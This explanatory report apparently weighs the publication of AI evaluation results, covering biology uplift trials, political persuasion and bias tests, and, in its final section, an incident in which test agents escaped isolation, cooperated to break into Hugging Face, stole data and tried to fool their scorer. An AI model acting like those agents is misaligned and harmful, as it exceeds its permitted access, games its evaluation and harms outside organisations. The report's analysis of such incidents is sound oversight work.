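Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both models and people's skill in using them are changing. Companies also build biology tools on top of general models. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But the heaviest AI users were no more likely than others to succeed at growing cells, so more use might not help.

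One trial also can't show a trend. If a trial in 2027 found a success rate of 20 percent with AI and 6 percent without it, the 2025 result would still be correct, but it would describe models that most people no longer used. It would be useful mainly as a baseline for how many novices succeed without AI.

In an account published by METR, a researcher who helped run the trial explains why such results come late. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. They often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas this trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. The researcher suggests running such a trial about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests that developers run on every model are still reliable.

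That schedule would leave some models in use for months before anyone tested them with novices. The researcher considers this tolerable if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards later and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The schedule wouldn't suit downloadable models such as GPT-2.

### What Anthropic publishes about each model

Developers can't wait for a long trial, so they publish quicker tests in system cards. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic compared groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, lists no human uplift trial for the other six.

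Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME (Perrigo, 2025) that Opus 4 had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company couldn't rule out a level of uplift that called for stricter safeguards, so Anthropic applied them.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to describe CB-2 as helping moderately resourced teams that included experts. Under the new wording, a model reaches CB-2 only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification,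 but the new test sounds harder to meet. If it is, a later model could stay below the threshold with results that might have crossed the old one.

| Model | Released | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out uplift that called for stricter safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
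| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Not CB-2 |

The two judgements from the summer look identical in the table, but Anthropic called the one on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic was uncertain about Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, but judged that it would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

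Anthropic also tests whether its most capable models help experts. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, says that in a trial with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, no participant produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and credible. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes the results for the November model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was still poor at judging which ideas were new.

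The participants had 16 hours, so with eight-hour working days, the graders' estimates amount to a speedup of about seven and a half times for Mythos 5.2 and about four times for Opus 5.5. But these estimates are guesses about work that nobody did, and a control group would have been better evidence. Of the 32 participants in the two scenarios, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the model, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In the 2025 laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping.

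### What a malicious group could learn

The laboratory trial would do little to help a malicious group choose a model. Participants could switch between models from three companies, and two of those models became available only in August, so the trial gives one success rate for the whole mixture, not one for each version. Its main finding is also discouraging for such a group, because about 19 in 20 novices failed to complete the core tasks even with a laboratory and materials provided.

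A trial that gave each group of participants a different model would be more revealing. A malicious group can easily check how often a chatbot refuses a question, but it couldn't easily repeat an eight-week experiment on 153 people. Publishing the trial's results could therefore help it much more than publishing a table of refusal rates. The results would help most if a cheap or downloadable model did unexpectedly well, since the malicious group could then get a model it might otherwise have overlooked.

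System cards give results for individual models, but the ranking is mostly predictable. Most people could guess that Mythos 5.2 is more useful to a biologist than Opus 5.5. The size of the difference is less obvious, and a large enough one could be an idea hazard, because learning of it could persuade a group to try something it had considered beyond its abilities.

Anthropic tests models without their safeguards, so a high result may come from a model that outsiders can't get. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. Organizations must apply to use Mythos 5.2 for such work. A malicious group that read the November results would know which model to seek, but would still have to deceive Anthropic, steal access or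 find a way around the filters.

Stealing access to a model is a realistic worry. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, workers at a contractor that labels data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in April 2026 and had access to Mythos Preview, which wasn't public, for about two weeks. Nothing in the article suggests that they wanted it for biology or chose it because of a published score.

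Anthropic's records of actual misuse don't show people choosing models based on their biology results either. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* summarizes a company report on cases between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at research that could have supported biological weapons. None of the biology cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. Those models' strict safeguards may have kept such users away, but the models were also available for only part of the period. Without knowing how many biology conversations people had with each model, nobody can tell whether misusers avoided them.

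### What defenders would lose

The laboratory trial changed some experts' minds. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results came out, the median respondent expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists expected 40 percent.

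The researchers also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Estimates moved closer together, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts by then, which could explain some of the agreement.

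If the team had kept the result secret, many of these experts would presumably have continued to overestimate how much AI helped novices in 2025. Secrecy would be more dangerous if a later trial found a large effect. When the researchers asked respondents to imagine that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, the median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose to 0.7 percent. Governments that didn't know about such a result might not strengthen other defenses, such as checks on who can order DNA.

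Regulators also need the results for successive models, not just whether each one passed, so that they can see gradual change. The estimated time saved rose from 8.4 to 15 working days between two Anthropic models, though the company judged that neither crossed the CB-2 threshold. Several modest increases could add up to a serious one, as with the sizes of GPT-2.

### What researchers and companies hold back

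Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks of publishing, and the board authorized publication. One of its ten members represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial. That gave AI developers a small say in whether the public saw a result about their own products, although the published result was reassuring for them.

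The researchers published their analysis code and statistical plan, but their data statement doesn't offer the participants' conversations with the models. The conversations would probably be more useful to a malicious group than any success rate, because they would show which questions got useful answers. Publishing them would also raise privacy concerns. Without them, outsiders can check how the team calculated its figures, but not whether participants failed because they got bad advice from the models or because they misunderstood good advice.

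Anthropic publishes graders' scores and general descriptions of a model's weaknesses, but not the weapons plans that participants wrote, because even a poor plan might contain something useful. *Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) lists the scope of redactions among the recent changes to the company's safety policy. Written rules for redaction help because a company could otherwise black out an embarrassing result and call it dangerous.

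As with the IRS's audit models, overall success rates are the easiest to defend publishing. A list of the exact points at which a model misleads its users could help developers decide what to monitor, but publishing it is riskier because a malicious group could learn when to get a second opinion.

### Whether outsiders can check the safety claims

Critics say that developers publish too little for outsiders to judge their conclusions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported strong biology results without explaining how those results showed that their models were safe. He also thought the companies' tests didn't reveal everything the models could do, and that outsiders couldn't tell how much the tests missed. In a comment under the post, he conceded that such tests might not matter much.

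More than a year later, Zvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the CB-2 threshold but complained that Anthropic hadn't said what result would have crossed it. If nobody knows that, a trial of 15 working days can't confirm or contradict the company's judgement. Anthropic could fix this by stating a figure before it tests the next model, without releasing any biological information.

Anthropic relies on several kinds of evidence, including tests by experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, and one number might not capture all of it. In 2025 it also treated uncertainty about whether its model was dangerous as a reason for stricter safeguards, so it didn't need to prove that the model was harmless. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that published tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic's precautions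 were largely justified because the tests couldn't settle the question.

It does need to show that its safeguards work, and outsiders have trouble checking that too. Clubic reports that the filters on biological weapons were off for eleven months on platforms where some 50,000 contractors rated Claude's answers. When Anthropic discovered the mistake, it used another model to search about 133 million exchanges. After setting aside those from its own staff and from deliberate safety tests, it reviewed the 62 remaining flagged conversations by hand and found no clearly worrying misuse. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic described it in its August risk report, where it also raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that it had missed similar problems.

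## Persuasion and political slant: results that parties can use

A campaign can use published results on AI versions to find the model that is best at changing voters' minds, and a politician can use them to accuse a developer of building a model that favors the other side. These results come mostly from tests in which researchers either pay people to discuss policy with a chatbot and measure how far their views move, or ask the chatbot political questions and grade its answers.

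### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Kreps and her colleagues found in 2020 that reading GPT-2's news stories did little to change people's views on policy. Newer models can respond to people's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of these models on 707 political issues. They ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 participants in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

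Talking to a model changed people's views 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The third experiment also found differences between models.

| Model | Average shift toward the model's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 |

The most and least persuasive of the four models are both versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues think the two are about the same size, so they attribute the gap to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. They estimate that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. A campaign that read "GPT-4o is the most persuasive" without the version's date could easily have ended up with the weaker one.

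The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's, which matters to a party that will have to answer for what its chatbot told voters.

### Which findings a campaign could copy

The easiest finding for a party to copy is which instruction makes a model most persuasive. The researchers tried eight instructions, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and asking about their views before arguing. The most effective was to give a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the listener, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

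Training a model to persuade takes more work. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much the person's view would change. Another model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's view most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, from about 6 points to about 9. Llama caught up with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but not with the stronger version from March 2025. Hackenburg's statement in a University of Oxford announcement that very small, widely available models can be made as persuasive as massive proprietary ones is therefore a little too broad.

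A campaign would have to run its own conversations to repeat this. Paying participants £12 an hour for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, which a national party could afford but a local activist group probably couldn't.

Some of the results would give a campaign a reason to avoid dishonest methods. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Even so, the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training got nearly 30 percent of their claims wrong, and they shifted initial opponents' views by 26.5 points.

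### Advice that stopped working

The advice to supply facts did not hold for every newer model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, with 19,145 participants, that reused the same instruction. The chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage in the United States and about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. The table shows results from the second experiment, in November 2025. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so they can't be compared directly with Hackenburg's.

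| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the plain instruction and last with the factual instruction. A campaign that had followed the 2025 advice with GPT-5 would have lost almost half its effect. The margins of error in the table are wide, but GPT-4.1 also did worse with the factual instruction in the first experiment, so the drop probably isn't due to chance.

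Chen and colleagues also rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. People tended to change their minds more when the chatbot urged them to do something, such as call their representative or sign a petition, while citing sources and numbers made no clear difference. GPT-5 urged people to act especially often when it had the plain instruction. These are only correlations. A chatbot may, for example, suggest signing a petition because the person already seems to be changing their mind.

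Claude came first overall in both experiments, so a party could reasonably start with it. But its lead over GPT-5 on the minimum wage was about two percentage points, which could be chance, and the study covered only two issues. To find the model that worked best for its own message, a party would still have to run its own tests. The published ranking would mostly save it from testing models that were unlikely to do best.

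### Debate champions and canvassers

Campaigns also need to know whether a chatbot persuades better than the people they already employ. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first posted in June 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

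The researchers gave the humans a lot of help. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policies, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also ran a tournament with 1,154 contestants to find skilled amateurs.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
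| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to win by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that human campaigners might catch up by sending paragraphs written in advance, though the experiment did not let the debaters paste in text.

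This explanation fits the 2025 result about facts better than it fits Chen's. All the AI persuaders in these three experiments were told to use information, so the experiments can't show whether GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, would have done better without that instruction.

The fourth experiment measured real donations. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising company, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The company had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years, so its staff knew the cause well. However, giving away part of an unexpected £1 is very different from changing one's vote.

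When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. A campaign could respond by saving its chatbot for the last weeks before an election, or by having it talk to the same voters repeatedly, though nobody has shown that repetition works.

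Getting voters to talk to a party's chatbot may be harder than persuading them. The participants were paid, and they spent a median of 14 minutes on each political conversation. Few voters would talk to a party's chatbot for that long.

### What the researchers held back

The teams published most of what a campaign would want. The 2026 paper comes with its code, its data and the exact instructions for each AI. The researchers also say that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best, so a reader doesn't have to work out the ranking.

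Hackenburg and colleagues withheld nearly all the conversations, publishing only 24 examples. They explain that transcripts often contain personal data, and that transcripts labeled with how far each person's view moved "could be used to train persuasion models". The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of them work, doesn't allow transcripts to be shared with third parties.

The second reason is a clear example of a data hazard, and the researchers have unusually good evidence for it because they had trained such a system themselves. In their 2025 results, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain. The danger lies in the outcome labels, because the gain came from a model that had used them to learn to predict how each conversation would turn out.

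Labeled transcripts seem far less useful for training canvassers than for training models. During coaching, the debaters saw their own conversations marked with the change each had produced, and could ask what the AI would have written at any point. Eight hours of coaching improved their results by one point, which could be chance.

The drawback of withholding them is that outsiders can't recheck whether the AI's claims were true. That matters here because the participants couldn't tell either. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

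The 2025 paper warns that people with little computing power could train a persuasive model and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. The 2026 paper focuses more on powerful groups, which could replace their professional persuaders with the best AI, but it also suggests that cheap persuasion might help small charities compete with rich ones. It cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, but it doesn't claim that anyone chose a model because of a published persuasion score.

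Power could also go to the companies that make the models. If both parties use the same chatbot, its developer could favor one of them by deciding which positions the chatbot will argue for. Politicians already accuse developers of biasing their models, which is why companies have started to publish tests of political slant.

### Three ways to measure slant

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses pairs of opposing requests, such as one for an essay in favor of a wealth tax and one for an essay against it. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the score reflects how well a chatbot presents and engages with opposing views, and Anthropic also looks at how often the chatbot refuses. Two recent Claude models scored 94 and 95 percent for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

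*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, a news report, compares Claude only with GPT-5 and Llama 4, both of which Claude beat. But Anthropic's results put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 slightly ahead of Claude. A reader who saw only the news report would think Claude came first.

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test covers five kinds of bias, such as giving the model's own political opinions or covering only one side of an issue. OpenAI found GPT-5 less biased than its older models. It also estimated from real use that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of bias. That figure covers all replies, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 100 were political, the same estimate would mean that up to 1 percent of political replies were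 biased.

Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors had Americans read answers from a range of models to political questions and judge which way they leaned. Harrison (2025), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a lean to the left. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least. The researchers also found that many models gave more neutral answers when told to, and that more people trusted those answers.

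| Test | What counts as a good result | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Equal help for both sides | Claude, with a partial check by GPT-5 |
| OpenAI | None of five kinds of bias | An OpenAI model |
| Hall and coauthors | Answers that readers don't see as leaning either way | Members of the public |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. It could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, then say it favors the tax when a user asks for its opinion. The essays would score well on Anthropic's paired test, but the opinion would lower the model's score on OpenAI's. Readers can also see slant in a correct answer if the facts on that question suit one party, and they can fail to object to an answer that is inaccurate.

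### How the scoring changes the ranking

The choice of judge affects the grades even when the questions are the same. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers, including its own, and then had GPT-5 regrade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

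Suppose a model gets 100 pairs of requests and treats both sides alike in 70 of them. In the other 30, it writes the essay for one side but gives the other only a polite summary of the debate. A strict grader would score the model at 70 percent, but a grader who accepted the summaries in 20 of those pairs would score it at 90 percent. The more lenient grading would move the model from far behind GPT-5 to level with it.

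Meta could fairly use this disagreement to dispute Llama 4's score. Meta's critics could answer that a summary is no use to someone who wanted an essay, and that a model that gives only one side what it asked for is biased. The two graders use different standards of fairness, and testing more prompts wouldn't settle which standard is right. Anthropic acknowledged that people don't agree on what political bias is or how to measure it.

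Chen's experiments measured slant in a newer way, by comparing how persuasive chatbots were on each side of an issue. The chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26.2 percent of its listeners when it argued for the two policies and 11.8 percent when it argued against them. A test that counted refusals would have missed this difference, because the chatbots almost never refused to argue for a position.

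A Republican politician could wrongly present those figures as proof that Claude works harder for Democrats. The researchers assigned each person a chatbot that disagreed with them, so the liberal arguments went to people who opposed the policies and the conservative ones to people who supported them. The first group may have been easier to persuade. To tell whether the difference came from Claude or from the audience, researchers would need people with similar views to hear both sides' arguments.

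### The executive order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and criticizes models that put diversity goals ahead of accuracy. It doesn't restrict what companies offer the public.

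The order offers three anecdotes as evidence. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made images celebrating those of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if that was the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order gives no company, version or date for any of them, and no figure for how often such responses occurred.

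The first anecdote matches a well-known episode with Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google quickly stopped Gemini from making pictures of people while it worked on the problem. The failure was real, but by the time of the order in July 2025 it was 17 months old, and nobody could use the version that produced it any more. Judging whether the government should buy Gemini at that point would have required results for the current version.

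In December 2025, the White House budget office issued the purchasing rules, which tell agencies to ask vendors for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. Agencies can also ask how a vendor tested for bias. The order lets vendors show that they comply by disclosing the instructions they give a model or their own evaluations of it. Neither the order nor the rules set a minimum score, so a vendor has good reason to choose a test on which its model does well.

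Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's November results to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing fits, and a company that sells to the government would want to look neutral, so the campaign may have affected how prominently Anthropic presented the work. But it can't have been the original reason for the work, because Anthropic says it has reported on political bias for each of its models since February 2025, five months before the order.

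### The Missouri letters

Two weeks before the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He suggested that the companies might be breaking the state's consumer protection law by offering chatbots that gave misleading answers about Trump, and he demanded internal records on how they shape the chatbots' answers.

Bailey relied on a test by a conservative website, which had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Trump last, two put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to rank anyone. Microsoft still received the same complaint as the other companies.

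This is very weak evidence of a policy against Trump. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a single answer from each doesn't show what most users would get. The site also asked about only one subject, and chatbots that ranked Trump last on antisemitism might have ranked him first on another. They also had to rank somebody last. At most, the test shows that the industry's chatbots disagreed with each other.

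Bailey also treated the rankings as factual errors. A chatbot can get a checkable fact wrong when it explains its ranking, such as the date a president moved an embassy. But no record can settle which president was best on antisemitism, because the answer depends on how much weight a person gives to foreign policy, public statements or hate crimes.

### Whether open methods answer the accusation

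Developers can answer accusations of bias by publishing their methods, so that people on every side can check the results. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* includes its questions, grading criteria and formulas, and Anthropic says it hopes the industry will agree on how to measure bias. A Republican who distrusts Claude as a judge can run the same questions with a different model as the judge. Anthropic did this itself with GPT-5 and published the results, which is how readers know about the dispute over Llama 4.

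The reply works less well for the executive order. Its anecdotes weren't collected systematically, and outsiders can't rerun the February 2024 version of Gemini. The best defense would have been a dated record of the same test on each version, which both Google and the government could have used to show whether the fault remained. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests too late to be evidence for or against the order.

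In Missouri, openness helped to expose a mistake. The website had published its question and the chatbots' answers, so readers could see that Copilot had never ranked Trump last. Anyone could also ask the chatbots the same question again, but a different answer wouldn't have proved the website wrong, since the companies might have changed their chatbots in the meantime or the answer might have varied by chance. A useful record would have included the version, the date and the results of many attempts.

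Publishing the questions also makes it easier to cheat. A developer could train its model to be even-handed on Anthropic's list and leave it slanted on everything else. Testers could keep some questions private to catch this, as METR does with its tasks, but then the accused company and its critics would have to trust whoever holds those questions. An independent auditor could hold them, if both sides could agree on one.

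Trump's order drew on memorable failures, and Bailey's Missouri letters drew on six answers. Neither used a large published comparison of versions, and both would have been possible even if OpenAI, Anthropic and the Stanford researchers had never published anything. Keeping systematic tests secret would not have protected developers from either, and would have left them with less to say in reply.

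## Reports on the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators published accounts of the attack over the next six weeks. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had also targeted real people and organizations. Both incidents happened during testing, not deployment. The public needed to know which models had misbehaved and whether anyone had been careless, but a full account could also give attackers ideas or give competitors something to quote against whoever published it.

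### How the test went wrong

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to test the limits of the models' abilities. It still meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but both precautions failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they copied private data and four private code repositories.

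OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, study the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to tasks that no agent could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, came across each other and began to cooperate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They recognized that the attack went beyond their assignment, and some expressed ethical doubts, but those doubts very rarely changed what they did.

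OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble before the events that led to Hugging Face, which began on July 8. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 the company took an internal service offline because agents had compromised it. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

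### Six weeks of disclosures

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face told users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It wondered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, but for five days anyone who wanted to blame open-weight models could have quoted the disclosure.

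OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. An alert on July 19 led its staff to a store of stolen files that contained login credentials for Hugging Face. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face already had. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

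Hugging Face followed on July 27 with a technical timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its count of about 17,600 recovered actions. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages. A shorter OpenAI post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the incident in general terms.

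In its July timeline, Hugging Face said it believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, later concluded that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had records of the agents' actions on its systems but not of their reasoning. A critic who relied on its timeline would have accused the models of the wrong kind of cheating.

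OpenAI revised its account too, for example adding that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such changes are harmless if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew at each point, and that the real failure would be to make changes without disclosing them.

### What each account left out

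| Date | Publisher | What it published | What it left out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | The break-in and advice to users | Whose agents attacked, and whether they reached customer data | Not yet known |
| July 27 | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline | Any actions it couldn't recover | Gaps in the evidence |
| August 4 | AISI | Counts for two models and the main behaviors | Names of the software project and the people targeted | None stated |
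| August 26 | OpenAI | The course of the attack and the alerts it missed | The name of an outside service, "Organization 1" | Probably to spare a company that nobody had linked to the attack |
| August 26 | Wijk and colleagues | The agents' messages and reasoning | How OpenAI trained its research model, some figures and most of the verbatim reasoning | OpenAI's intellectual property |

The public loses little from the first four omissions. Readers can judge OpenAI's conduct without knowing who Organization 1 is, and AISI's test without knowing the name of a volunteer whom an agent tried to deceive.

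The last omission, which concerns how a model was trained, matters more. Most of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI says it trained this model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities. One researcher told the investigators that training in cooperation might explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. That question was outside the investigation's agreed scope, and OpenAI removed some of the context about the model's training. Competitors might well benefit from those details, so OpenAI had good reason to protect them, but the details could also help show whether the training caused the attack.

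OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private version had more than 100 verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30, so they paraphrased others. In return, they could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore see where material is missing, which makes this arrangement better than the one for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, under which OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion.

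The investigation was still narrow in scope. It did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the company had handled its own inquiry. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196.

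Most of those transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyze them. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. They saw no sign that it lied but couldn't rule that out. They also admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in the future affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

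A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had taken full credit for an independent investigation while imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, required by law if necessary.

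A rival could easily misuse the report's figures to claim that Sol is 19 times safer than the research model, since about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and 5 percent on Sol. A fair comparison would need the number of agents launched on each model, which can't be worked out from the total of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched on several models.

The investigators' broader set allows a partial check because it covers agents that used the message board, 1,074 on the research model and 122 on Sol. If 5 percent of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, about 35 Sol agents took part, or 29 percent of those on the board, compared with 62 percent for the research model. A Sol agent that used the board would then have been about half as likely to take part, a much smaller difference than 19 to 1. This estimate is rough and doesn't account for how likely agents on each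 model were to find the board.

### Seventeen actions against two

AISI's figures allow a better comparison. Its *Incident Report* describes a test, run 122 times with seven models, in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the test conditions differed from those in which the public uses the models.

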